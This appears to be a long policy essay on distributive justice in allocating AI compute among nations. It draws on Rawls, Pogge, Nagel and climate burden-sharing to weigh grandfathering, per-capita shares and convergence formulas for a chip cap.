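Much of the modern debate starts from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that economic inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members, a rule known as the difference principle. He refused to apply it between countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) sets out the eight principles he proposed instead in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). They govern dealings between "peoples", which are roughly societies with their own territory and government. Under these principles, peoples are free and equal, and must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs and honour human rights. They must also help societies too poor or badly organised to govern themselves decently. That duty ends once a society can do so, however large the remaining gap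 in wealth.

Rawls's main reason was respect for a people's own choices. Countries decide how much to save and how to educate their children, and he thought political culture and institutions were the main causes of national wealth. Making one people compensate another for the results would disrespect the decisions of both.

This argument supports AI restrictions less than it seems to. Rawls would see no injustice if Malaysia had few data centres because Malaysians preferred to spend their money on something else, but if it has few because the US government refuses licences, the gap doesn't reflect a Malaysian choice. Rawls also objected to inequalities that stop peoples from dealing with one another as equals, for instance when they negotiate treaties, and a permanent freeze on chip holdings might well have that effect.

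Another reason to compare nations is that states sign treaties, license exports and inspect data centres, so a rule has to address them in any case. Self-determination also seems to matter regardless of its effect on anyone's income. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, colonial rule would be wrong even if it involved less violence than what came before.

One weakness of comparing nations' claims is that governments don't always speak for their peoples. Rawls was willing to treat some undemocratic societies as full members of the Society of Peoples, so people could become poor through policies they had no part in choosing. His defenders can reply that outsiders who overrule a government in the name of its citizens often serve their own interests, which is a reasonable concern about powerful states that sell AI chips.

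### The case for individuals

By contrast, the German philosopher Thomas Pogge holds in *Cosmopolitanism* that human beings are "the ultimate units of moral concern" and that nations matter only because of their members. He need not favor a world state, since separate states might serve individuals better. He objects that Rawls leaves international rules to negotiation between governments with unequal expertise and bargaining power, which tends to sideline individuals in poorer countries. That is a fair description of Malaysia's talks with Washington, and a country with nothing to bargain with would do worse.

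Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, argued in 1979 that trade and international institutions had already joined the world into one scheme of cooperation. He reasoned that fair-minded people choosing its rules should not know which country they belong to, and that they would then apply the difference principle to everyone. Brian Barry replied that trade alone doesn't create such duties, since prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons without becoming a single cooperative enterprise. AI supports Beitz's case better than pottery does, because a model may depend on American chip designs, Taiwanese packaging and text from almost every country. But Caney (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism and Justice*, argues that Beitz needs a level of interdependence above which the difference principle applies, and has no way of saying where it lies.

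Simon Caney, a British political theorist, avoids the problem by dropping interdependence. He imagines two people with the same abilities and needs, one in a rich society and one in a poor society that has no contact with it. He can't see what entitles the person in the rich society to more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the lost island of Atlantis rose into a perfectly just world, and each inhabitant had a few diamonds, Caney's view would imply that the world had become unjust merely because somebody in it was better off. The example works against valuing equality for its own sake, but much less well against a claim to medicine or schooling, which is most of what AI could offer the poorest latecomers.

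Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, apply the individual view to technology. They use the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They admit that human rights support this claim only until people's basic needs are met, and that most uses of AI are not yet necessary to meet those needs. The claim to benefit is also separate from any right to govern the technology. Good, cheap access to a foreign model might satisfy the claim, so a government that wants its own chips needs a further argument.

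### Nagel's argument for stopping at the border

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, denies that the question of equal shares arises between countries. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (Nagel, 2005), he argues that a just order needs rules that large numbers of people reliably obey, and that only a sovereign state can guarantee this obedience. The state forces its citizens to obey in their own name, as if they had jointly written the law, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities its laws produce. No government rules the world in this way, so Nagel concludes that people in different countries don't owe one another equality.

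They do owe help to anyone facing starvation or preventable death. For Nagel, this duty depends on how badly off people are, not on the gap between rich and poor. They do not have to build the shared institutions that would create further duties, just as nobody is obliged to marry and have children. On this view, cutting off a clinic from a model that keeps its patients alive could be seriously wrong, but keeping Malaysia at a hundredth of American computing power would not in itself be unjust.

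Critics reply that states coerce people across borders too. In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, Cohen and Sabel (2006) argue that no country can realistically stay out of the World Trade Organization, so its rules bind citizens as well as governments. American export controls are an even clearer example, since they can restrict what a Malaysian company does with chips it already owns.

Nagel could answer that Washington doesn't claim to act in Malaysians' name and so doesn't owe them what it owes Americans. That is consistent, but it strangely implies that a government owes people less if it commands them without claiming to represent them. The political theorist Laura Valentini suggests a middle way, in which coercion between countries needs its own principles. For an export control, these might require evidence, a hearing and a way to get off the list, but not equal shares of the world's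 chips.

### When a government claims the right for its people

The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development gives the right to both persons and peoples, and its second article calls the human person "the central subject of development". Under the declaration, governments may make policy only for their people's benefit.

Under the African Charter, a people can hold the right even against its own government. Kriebitz and colleagues note that violations often affect indigenous communities. In 2009 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated this right by evicting the Endorois, a herding community, from their land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. The government had a development policy, but the Endorois gained little from it.

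A government that uses chips to watch dissidents or enrich the president's relatives has no claim to them under the Declaration, but its citizens keep their own claims. Whoever restricts the chips should therefore offer help in a form that the government can't easily capture, such as open-weight models or money paid directly to hospitals.

Pogge argues that international law rewards people who seize power, because it lets whoever controls a country sell its natural resources, such as oil, and borrow in its name. A treaty that gave a chip allowance to whoever controlled a country would add to that reward.

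### Counting high emitters instead of countries

Climate researchers have tried to count individuals while still giving the targets to states. Chakravarty, Chikkatur and colleagues (2008), in *Climate Policy Based on Individual Emissions*, an early version of a paper published in 2009, reinterpreted common but differentiated responsibilities as something individuals owe. People who emit the same amount count the same, wherever they live. The method has four steps:

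1. Estimate how income is distributed within each country, and from that how carbon dioxide emissions are distributed.
2. Combine all the countries and project the result to 2030, when 8.1 billion people were expected to emit 43 billion tonnes.
3. Choose a world target, such as 30 billion tonnes, and find the personal cap that would meet it if nobody exceeded the cap.
4. Add up the emissions above the cap in each country to get that country's required cut.

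If person *i* would emit *eᵢ* tonnes and the cap is *c*, a country's cut is

Σ max(*eᵢ* − *c*, 0)

summed over everyone who lives there. For a target of 30 billion tonnes, the cap came to 10.8 tonnes a year, and 1.13 billion people were above it.

| Region in 2030 | Population (millions) | People above the cap (millions) | Projected emissions (billion tonnes) | Emissions allowed (billion tonnes) |
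|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 365 | 267 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Other OECD countries | 931 | 276 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| China | 1,442 | 300 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| India | 1,442 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Africa | 1,438 | 23 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

China and India have the same projected population in the table, but China must make a large cut and India almost none. Africa must also cut, because it has a small number of high emitters. Chakravarty and colleagues therefore tested a floor that would let the poorest 2.7 billion people emit one tonne each. The floor lowered the cap only to 9.6 tonnes and raised Africa's allowance to 2.2 billion tonnes, above its projected emissions.

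The idea has become more relevant since then. *Understanding the Climate Debt of Extreme Wealth* (Leutner 2026) reports that 63% of the inequality in individual emissions is now within countries.

Critics questioned both the fairness of the method and its data. EcoEquity's *One billion high emitters* (2009) pointed out that equal shares of 30 billion tonnes would be about 3.7 tonnes each. A cap of 10.8 tonnes lets well-off people emit nearly three times that, and the method ignores past emissions and the ability to pay. Grubler and Pachauri (2009), in *Problems with burden-sharing proposal among one billion high emitters*, doubted that emissions rise with income in the same way everywhere. The version with the floor projected 2 million high emitters in India in 2030, although social scientists estimated that about 10 million Indians already had a Western European middle-class lifestyle.

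An AI version couldn't simply replace tonnes with FLOP, because the most serious fears about AI concern a few very large training runs. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night adds almost nothing to that danger, so measuring personal use would single out the wrong people.

Measuring the computing power that each organisation controls would come closer. It would pick out very few high users, because a handful of American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Unlike a person, though, a company can split into subsidiaries to stay under a cap, and negotiators would have to decide whether Microsoft's chips in Johor count as American or Malaysian. Measuring personal income from AI, including income from shares, would identify the rich beneficiaries in poor countries. But it is a better basis for deciding who pays than for dividing the limit, because a shareholder's income doesn't measure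 danger.

### Countries and people that fit badly

China has frontier AI companies, so it isn't a latecomer, but it still calls itself a developing country. In September 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, said China would seek no new special treatment in WTO negotiations. Cai and Guan (2026) report in *The Differentiated Global South* that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Although they work at Fudan University in Shanghai, they leave China out of their four types of Global South country and describe it as one of the powers whose rules those countries must adapt to.

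China is best classified separately for each purpose. It belongs with the leading AI nations when negotiators divide a limit on frontier training. A poor farmer in Guizhou has the same claim to the benefits of AI as a poor farmer in Bolivia, but China's government has far more means to meet that claim than Bolivia's does.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are rich but have been much less prominent at the frontier of AI. Cai and Guan group them with India and Brazil as countries that want technological and regulatory autonomy. A chip control may keep the two Gulf states behind or dependent, but it would be hard to argue that it keeps them poor. Counting individuals complicates the comparison further, because nearly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, many of them low-paid workers from South Asia whom an argument about the Emirati people could easily leave out.

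Both ways of dividing chips give silly results for small island states. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would get five H100s per inhabitant if every state had an equal allowance, but only a third of a chip in total if the allowance were one chip for every 29,000 people. It would gain more from rented computing power or a share in a regional data centre. Cai and Guan add that such countries depend heavily on rules drafted by UNESCO or regional organisations, so a say in the drafting may matter more to them than any allowance.

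The June 2026 directive is a different kind of case because it sorted individuals by nationality. It treated all foreign states alike, since a Briton and a Kenyan lost the same access. But it could treat colleagues doing the same job differently because, as Mayer Brown notes, it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Pogge regards nationality as an accident of birth, like race or sex, so in his view sorting people by it required a very good reason.

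Nagel's theory gives little support to claims of justice across borders, but under it an Indian engineer in California has a stronger complaint than a user in Mumbai. She obeys American law and pays American taxes, so she has much of the relationship with the American state that Nagel thinks creates duties of justice.

### Allocating to states and justifying to persons

One workable compromise is to give chip allowances to states but justify the terms to individuals. States would sign the treaty and hold the allowances, because only they can enforce it. Before agreeing to the terms, negotiators would compare how the worst-off people in each country would fare under them and under realistic alternatives. A government that wanted a larger allowance would have to publish who would use the chips and who would benefit. Everyone would keep some minimum access to useful models whatever their government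 did, as with the one-tonne floor, and no rule would exclude people solely because of their nationality.

Caney could accept this structure, since he defends a mild cosmopolitanism in which some principles apply to everyone and others apply within a state. Rawls's followers could accept the minimum where human rights depend on it, but they would be wary of the rest. Nagel's followers would probably accept only what prevents severe hardship.

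Their wariness is reasonable, because a powerful state could use the question of who gains as an excuse to refuse chips to governments it dislikes. Robert Socolow, one of the climate paper's authors, says in Princeton University's *New Princeton method may help allocate carbon emissions responsibility among nations* (2009) that UN rules and customs make it difficult to examine what happens inside countries. Asking the leading states the same question would reduce this wariness. The US government, too, might struggle to show what an American who lost a job to AI had gained from it.

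The information needed to compare individuals' claims may not exist either. The high-emitter method had income surveys and national energy statistics to draw on, and its figure for India was still doubtful. Nobody has similar data on who benefits from a data centre.

Some people also have no state to hold an allowance for them. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, despite its importance to the chip supply, and a refugee may have no government willing to make a claim on their behalf.

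The compromise doesn't settle what to do when a people and some of its members want different things. A country might choose a weaker domestic model over a better foreign one to avoid depending on others. Voters are entitled to make that choice, but much of the harm will fall on patients who receive worse diagnoses. The minimum would protect their access to a useful model, though perhaps not to the best one.

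## Deciding whether early developers may keep what they have

Any treaty that gave states chip allowances would start from very unequal holdings, with most chips in the United States. Companies and governments that already have chips and models will ask to keep them. Economists and lawyers use the term "grandfathering" for rules that favour early users because they came first, and it takes two forms.

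One form hands out future entitlements in proportion to past use. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the usual formula from emissions trading:

Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ

Here Hᵢ is what company *i* used in some past period, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and Aᵢ is the company's allowance. The other form exempts whatever existed before a rule took effect. The US Clean Air Act exempted old coal-fired power plants this way, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would do the same for existing models. A share of future entitlements can last forever, whereas an exemption for a machine ends when the machine wears out.

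### Why early builders might deserve to keep something

Almost all the philosophical work on grandfathering concerns greenhouse gases, and most of it is critical of the practice. In the best-known defence, *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Bovens (2011) starts from John Locke's seventeenth-century account of property in land. People may fence off part of an unused common if they leave "enough and as good" for others and take no more than they can work. Some fence large plots, some small ones, and some none. When good land runs short, the community closes the common and the owners keep their unequal plots, which few people would call unfair.

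Bovens thinks the same reasoning has some force for the atmosphere. The first steam engines harmed nobody, and their owners were putting an unused resource to work. Industry later went well past the safe limit, which complicates the argument, but he compares this to people discovering too late that they have been overfishing a lake. They would all have to cut back, yet nobody would think of giving everyone who lives near the lake an equal catch. So only investments made before the limit was reached deserve some respect.

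He doesn't take this very far. He says that fixing American and Indian emissions per head at a ratio of 100 to 1 for ever would be "bordering on moral madness". Under the scheme he prefers, shares start out unequal and steadily converge, and rich countries help pay for the change.

Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, rejects the idea that emitting earns anybody a right, but defends a moderate version of grandfathering by its effects, in which past use is one reason among several for a larger share. Suppose two equally well-off people emit 6 and 3 tonnes and must cut their total to 5. If each gets 2 tonnes, one tonne is left. Without it, the larger emitter would have to cut her emissions by two-thirds and the smaller emitter by only one-third, so it probably does more good for the larger emitter. Knight puts basic needs first, so the argument matters mainly between rich countries.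 It might favour the United States over France, but would hardly favour it over Malawi.

A related argument appeals to people's plans. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, point out that people choose careers and homes on the assumption that the rules will stay roughly as they are. They think acting on such an expectation can be permissible, even if it leads to more than a fair share of emissions, on any of four grounds:

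- The person could not have been expected to know that the share was unfair.
- Acting on the expectation breaks no generally agreed moral principle.
- There was no morally better alternative.
- Changing course would have cost far too much for the good it did.

Even then, the expectation is only a reason to make the transition as gentle as an effective policy allows. Nobody has a right to have the expectation fulfilled.

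A cap would disrupt AI companies' plans. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), one frontier laboratory reports buying most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. A sudden limit could leave such a company paying for machines it is not allowed to run.

AI companies can hardly claim that they didn't know the risks. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 statement in which hundreds of prominent people warned of extinction from AI, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. A better excuse is that a laboratory that stopped alone would have changed little because its rivals would have carried on, but this no longer applies once a treaty binds the rivals too.

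In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017), Rudolf Schuessler argues for cushioning people against shocks they did nothing to deserve, which for climate policy means giving industrial countries time to adapt. Applied to AI, this argument supports protecting customers more than companies. A hospital that built its records system around a model, but had no part in the race to train bigger ones, would be unlucky if restrictions took that model away.

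### Objections, and the argument that leaders won't sign otherwise

Simon Caney objects that grandfathering would lock developing countries into poverty and that it "remunerates people for behavior that has caused the problem". Schuessler adds the comparison that someone who has eaten a cake quickly while others nibbled has no claim to go on eating at the same rate. Kamminga (2020) quotes Caney's objections at length in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* before arguing against them.

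Caney's point about poverty defeats only the strong version, in which nothing but past use counts, because Bovens and Knight both allow for basic needs. The objection about rewarding those who caused the problem is harder to answer. Knight replies that we can let people continue an activity without approving of how they started it, since stopping may now harm them more than never starting would have. This is reasonable for a commuter who needs a car, but much less persuasive for a company that kept expanding after warning of the danger.

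Knight argues against Bovens that Locke's rule is attractive because everybody had the same chance to fence off land, but people born after the common closed never had that chance. A Malawian engineer who graduates in 2030 would be in the same position under a treaty signed in 2027.

Another, blunter argument is that the leading states won't sign a treaty that takes away what they have. Scher and colleagues accept that American and Chinese strategic interests "must be accommodated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes similar views about emissions. Eric Posner and David Weisbach hold that a climate treaty is feasible only if it leaves no signatory worse off. John Broome would let the present generation pass the cost to future people, which he considers unjust but worth accepting to get an effective treaty. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental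 cases, finds that grandfathering can be the only possible mechanism.

Even if all of this is true, the result may not be fair. Knight compares such deals to protection money, which a shopkeeper may be right to pay even though the gang has no right to it. If leaders deserve to keep their holdings, Malaysian operators deserve to keep theirs on the same terms. But if leaders keep them only because they could wreck the treaty, negotiators should concede only what is needed to secure a signature, and should set an end date for the concession. A draft that protects only the holdings of powerful states is a concession to their power, regardless of how the preamble justifies it.

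### Are chips and models like fenced land?

In one way AI suits the Lockean argument better than emissions do, because chips are manufactured rather than found. Kamminga argues that even oil was nearly worthless until people invented drilling and engines, so industrial societies made the resource they are accused of taking. Whether or not that is right about oil, it is plainly true of chips. Their owners also paid for them, and before any ban, one company's training run didn't stop anyone else from starting another.

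However, making something gives the maker a narrower claim than it seems to. A carpenter who makes a chair owns it, but has no right to stop others from making chairs. Kamminga also credits whole cultures, chiefly the West, which fits AI badly. On that view, a Portuguese data-centre owner would inherit some credit for the industrial revolution, while the Taiwanese engineers who package the chips would have a weaker claim.

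Other people also contributed to the models. Companies trained them on text from almost every country, usually without asking the writers. The finished models therefore rely on a great deal of unpaid labour, although copying a text doesn't deprive anyone of it the way fencing off land does. Taxpayers also funded much of the university research on neural networks. This public funding makes the leaders' claim less exclusive but doesn't cancel it, because latecomers could read the research too.

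Risk is a more serious problem for early developers' claim to keep what they have. Locke's conditions require that an appropriation leave nobody worse off, and Bovens accepts that harm to third parties, like scarcity, can close a common. A leading state that wants to ban new frontier models will argue that they endanger everyone. The stronger its case, the harder it is to maintain that its own companies harmed nobody by building such models. The state can consistently argue that present models are safe and only larger ones would be dangerous, but this protects only the models it counts as safe.

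A ban does not leave "enough and as good" for latecomers that want to build a frontier model, because they can no longer even try. Bovens thinks owners must keep meeting this condition, at least roughly, and he borrows an example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Several people own wells in a desert, and all but one run dry. The owner of the last well may not charge whatever he likes if it survived by luck, but he has a better case for doing so if it survived because he alone looked after it.

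Nozick argued that if a drought dries up every well but one, the owner of that well may not charge whatever he likes for water. A ban on new AI models would similarly remove competitors. The remaining suppliers would owe their position to the law, however skilful their engineers, so by Nozick's reasoning they would not be entitled to charge whatever the market would bear.

How much a latecomer loses also matters. Bovens sees little wrong with letting existing boat owners keep their licences on a crowded lake, because people without a licence can take up another hobby. A country barred from industrialising has no such alternative. For most latecomers today, being unable to train a frontier model is probably closer to being without a boat licence, provided that good models remain available to use. If the whole economy comes to run on AI, or suppliers cut off access, being unable to train one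 will be much more like being barred from industrialising.

### Existing models, existing chips and the right to stay ahead

Leaders tend to defend their position as a whole, but they may be asking for three different things, and an argument for one does not justify the others.

Early developers have the strongest case for keeping their existing models. People already rely on these models, including people in poor countries, and withdrawing them would be the kind of abrupt loss that Knight and Schuessler want to soften. This argument covers only models already in use, since nobody depends on a model that hasn't been trained yet, and it weakens as customers find substitutes. Nor can a company use it to object to a latecomer training an equally capable model.

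Existing chips are ordinary, lawfully bought property, which is a good reason not to confiscate them. But they can still train new models, so letting a company keep its chips doesn't settle what it may do with them. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this by requiring monitored facilities.

Early developers who keep their old chips may gain more than they paid for. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a company that bought the last generation of hardware can sell computing power for little more than its running costs, while a new competitor must also recover the price of its machines. The paper also predicts that shortages will keep old hardware in service for longer. A treaty that limited chip production would deliberately create a shortage and raise the value of every chip already installed. Respect for investment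 may justify returning what the owners spent, but it doesn't justify letting them keep that added value.

A right to replace worn-out chips goes further than a right to keep them, because it turns a temporary exemption into a permanent share. Negotiators could easily miss this, because replacement sounds like routine maintenance.

None of these arguments supports **a right to stay ahead**. Work can entitle someone to a thing, or to a fair return, but not to a guarantee that others will never equal them. Investors may have expected their company to keep its lead, but competitors were free to catch up when they invested. Keeping chips doesn't secure a lead either, because much of the research that Barnett examined needs little compute. To be sure of staying ahead, a leader would also need to restrict other people's research.

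The world might be safer if a responsible country leads, but that is a security argument, and the leader would have to prove it on security grounds. It would apply equally to a responsible country that had started late.

### The rush before the baseline date

If governments announced that a country's future chip allowance would depend on the chips it holds at the end of next year, they would reward the stockpiling that a coming ban already encourages. If each H100 installed by the deadline earned a permanent allowance worth, say, $10,000, the effective price of buying one early would fall from about $30,000 to $20,000. The rule would widen the gap between early developers and latecomers that it was meant to freeze.

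If a treaty exempted existing models, laboratories would hurry to finish their largest training runs before the deadline, probably with less testing, even though the treaty was meant to prevent those runs. Any laboratory that had held back out of caution would have less to keep. *Grandfathering* identifies the same problem in environmental policy, where the practice removes the incentive to cut pollution before a rule takes effect.

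The exemption also does harm after the deadline. Huber, a legal scholar, calls the exemption for American coal plants the most notorious example of over-generous relief. When new plants must meet strict standards and old ones need not, owners have a reason to keep the old ones running. An AI company might likewise keep an old model in service because its replacement would need approval. It therefore makes sense to exempt old models from a limit on training size but not from safety rules.

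Drafters have at least four remedies, and each solves a different part of the problem.

An **early baseline** uses holdings from before anyone expected the rule, so nobody can gain by rushing to build. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 did this by recognising only states that had tested a weapon before 1967. Reliable records must exist for the chosen date, which may be difficult for smuggled or rented chips. A single date can also be unrepresentative. Knight gives the example of a cold country that emits unusually little in one warm year. Averaging over several years would reduce such distortions. But any early date ignores recent growth, which would hurt a country such as Malaysia that has only just started to build.

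Backdating may seem unfair to people who invested in good faith. Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno (2022) say in *Legitimate Expectations* that governments should warn people whose expectations they are likely to frustrate, so that those people can adjust. Governments can give this warning and still use an early baseline. They can announce the limit two years ahead and say at once that purchases after the announcement, or after some earlier date, will earn no allowance. Companies then have time to adapt but no reason to stockpile.

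A **declining share** lowers γ in the formula each year, which reduces the reward for rushing but doesn't remove it. If everyone's allowance falls by 20% a year, a holder of a million chips may keep about 328,000 after five years, and a holder of a thousand may keep 328. The first holder still has a thousand times as many chips as the second, so a latecomer gains only if the treaty gives it some of what the leaders surrender.

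An **expiry date** fits the arguments for grandfathering best, because most of them justify only a transition period. Bovens says credit for good stewardship fades over generations, and a company's need for time to adapt fades much faster. Five years might be generous for an existing model. The political weakness is that early developers will lobby for extensions as the date approaches. Drafters can make extensions harder to win by having the exemption lapse automatically unless the restricted countries also vote to renew it.

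Under a **charge on retained holdings**, owners keep their chips but pay for the advantage that scarcity gives them. If the charge matched the $10,000 in the example above, buying early would bring no gain. It would also discourage companies from leaving machines idle, which Locke would have counted as waste. The amount would be hard to set because the value of an allowance depends on how strict the limit is. Rich companies might also pay without changing anything. Just as a 25% fee did not make an H200 safer, a charge would not make a dangerous model safer, so it is unsuitable for models that are too dangerous to run.

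These remedies work well together if drafters match them to what the leader is keeping. Existing models could stay in service until a fixed date, under the safety rules that apply to new ones. Owners could keep existing chips in monitored facilities if they paid a charge, but would have no automatic right to replace them. Both exemptions would use the same early baseline. If a leading state still refuses to sign without a guarantee that nobody will overtake it, the other parties may decide to grant one, but past use does not make that guarantee fair.

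## Dividing a global limit among countries: the formulas compared

After deciding what early developers may keep, negotiators still have to divide the rest of the limit among countries. They could borrow formulas that climate researchers have proposed since the early 1990s for dividing a global limit, but not every AI limit can be divided the way carbon emissions can.

A cap on chips comes closest to a global limit that can be divided among countries, because a treaty can fix a world total and allot each country a number of chips. A cap on computation could work in much the same way. Barnett describes giving each developer a budget of, for example, 10²¹ FLOP a month, which a regulator would renew at regular intervals.

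A ceiling on the size of a training run doesn't have to be divided among countries, because one country's run doesn't use up another's allowance. That is probably why draft treaties contain so little about national shares. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and the four that give numbers all ban training above a fixed size, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP but also want caps on chip production, which would have to be divided among countries.

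Governments could also try to ration risk itself. Suppose each large training run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which comes to about 10% for ten runs and 63% for a hundred. Governments that could tolerate 10% might in principle allow ten runs and share them out. In practice nobody can measure the chance for a model that doesn't exist yet. Sharing out the runs would also waste risk. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain the term "club good", which economists use for something that many people can use at once although its owner can shut others out, such as a satellite network. A frontier model is a good example. Ten countries that each train a similar model take ten times the risk, when sharing one model would give them most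 of the same benefit.

### Why carbon adds up and dangerous AI may not

Warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a fixed amount that the world can still emit. *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* (Raupach, Davis and colleagues, 2014) puts this amount at 1,400 billion tonnes from 2013 onwards, counting fossil fuels and industry, for an even chance of staying below 2°C. A tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and if one country emits less, another can emit more without changing the total.

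The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the general distinction in 1983. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, he contrasted goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions with goods that depend on the smallest one:

- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the minimum of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

A sea wall is a weakest-link good, because water comes in at the lowest stretch however high the rest is. If a single AI system could kill millions of people wherever its maker was based, protection against it would be much more like a sea wall than a carbon budget, because great care in 190 countries would not make up for one reckless laboratory.

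Weakest-link goods are also harder to secure when nobody knows how much is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024, *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*) ran a laboratory experiment in which groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly what it was. The uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where other players could not make up for one person's low contribution. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, because nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous.

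AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, classified AI differently, using a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett. The scheme lists climate protection under "aggregate effort" and disease eradication under "weakest link", but AI Impacts put AI under two other headings. It classed solving the technical problem of safety as a "single best effort", because one country's success would help everybody, and not seizing the benefits of superintelligence as "mutual restraint", like nuclear non-proliferation. The label matters to latecomers because, in Barrett's scheme, industrial countries help developing ones to pay for aggregate effort, but mutual restraint needs no cost-sharing. That would be a poor deal for a country that had to give up an industry it was about to build.

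If even one system of a certain kind would probably escape its makers' control, the safe limit is zero, which leaves nothing to divide among countries. They can then share only the safe uses of AI and the gains from them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests one way to do this, using tamper-resistant chips that enforce agreed rules. A leading state could place its model on other states' chips, where they could use it privately but not copy its weights, and the leading state could not take it back. The hardware is still only a proposal, but if it worked, it would address the complaint about dependence much better than a subscription does.

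### The formulas

To compare the formulas for a limit that can be divided, such as a cap on the world's chips, suppose a treaty caps AI compute at 100 units among three countries. Country A, roughly in the position of the United States, has 300 million people and holds 75 units. Country B has 1,400 million people and holds 20 units, and Country C has 1,300 million and holds 5.

Dividing by past use leaves the shares at 75, 20 and 5. This formula requires the least agreement, whatever the moral case for it, because no country has to move any chips.

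Equal shares per capita are the usual alternative. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued for dividing the earth's capacity to absorb emissions among countries in proportion to their populations. Under this formula, governments rather than individuals receive the permits, and A gets 10 units, B 46.7 and C 43.3. A would have to switch off or hand over 65 of its 75 units.

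Aubrey Meyer, a musician who became a climate campaigner in London, proposed moving from one to the other by stages. Under his *Contraction and Convergence* (2000), the world total falls to a safe level while national shares converge on equal shares per person by an agreed date. If convergence takes *T* years and proceeds evenly, a country's share in year *t* is

(1 − t/T) × past share + (t/T) × population share

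With *T* at 20 years and the total held at 100, C would have 14.6 units after five years, 24.2 after ten and 43.3 after 20. The choice of date matters a great deal, because 20 years is a reasonable time to replace power stations but a very long time in AI. C might receive its full share only after the most valuable uses had already gone to others.

Raupach and colleagues simplify Meyer's idea by fixing the mixture once and applying it to the whole quota:

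share = (1 − w) × past share + w × population share

Here *w* ranges from 0 (past use only) to 1 (population only). At *w* = 0.5, which is an arbitrary choice, A gets 42.5 units, B gets 33.3 and C gets 24.2. Each increase of 0.1 in *w* takes 6.5 units from A and gives 2.7 to B and 3.8 to C, so the negotiators would be bargaining over a single number, *w*.

For carbon, the halfway point (*w* = 0.5) looked like a good compromise. Raupach and colleagues found that equal shares per person would force North America to cut emissions by more than 15% a year, while past shares would leave developing countries with little room to grow. At the halfway point, North America would have to cut about 30% faster than under past shares, and Africa about 70% more slowly. The same compromise would be harder on Country A, because it holds seven and a half times the world average per person and would lose 43%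 of what it has.

Replacing past emissions with national income changed the results only moderately, because both mostly track how developed a country is. Negotiators may therefore gain little from arguing over whether to count chips, data centres or GDP, since the weight on population matters more. Counting emissions from further back made a much larger difference and left some rich regions with almost nothing. There is less reason to count far back with compute, because a chip scrapped last year takes up none of this year's cap, while much of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still in the air.

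In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that it is unfair to make poor people give up emissions they need for necessities so that richer people can keep emitting for luxuries. A treaty could apply this to AI by setting aside compute for basic needs and dividing the rest by another rule. At 10 units per billion people, the basic allowance would be 3 units for A, 14 for B and 13 for C. If the remaining 70 units were divided in proportion to past use, the totals would be 55.5, 28 and 16.5.

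A rule that protects subsistence compute is attractive, but somebody would have to define the term. It would surely include running a diagnostic model in a rural clinic and exclude making cartoon videos, but many other uses, such as a bank's fraud checks, fall in between. The protected share will be small if clinics and schools turn out to need little compute.

Greenhouse Development Rights, a framework that Baer, Athanasiou, Kartha and colleagues published in 2008, divides the cuts instead of the permits. It ignores the part of anyone's income below $7,500 a year. A country's capacity is its share of all the world's income above that line, and its responsibility is its share of emissions since 1990, leaving out those that come from consumption below the line. The responsibility-capacity index is the average of the two. Applied to compute, the formula would be

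allowance = projected holdings − index × total cut

Suppose that without a treaty country A would reach 110 units, B 36 and C 14. The total would be 160, so under a global limit of 100 the countries must forgo 60. If A has 80% of the responsibility and 60% of the capacity, its index is the average of the two, 70%, and it must forgo 42 units. If B's index is 25% and C's is 5%, they must forgo 15 and 3 units. The allowances are then 68 for A, 21 for B and 11 for C.

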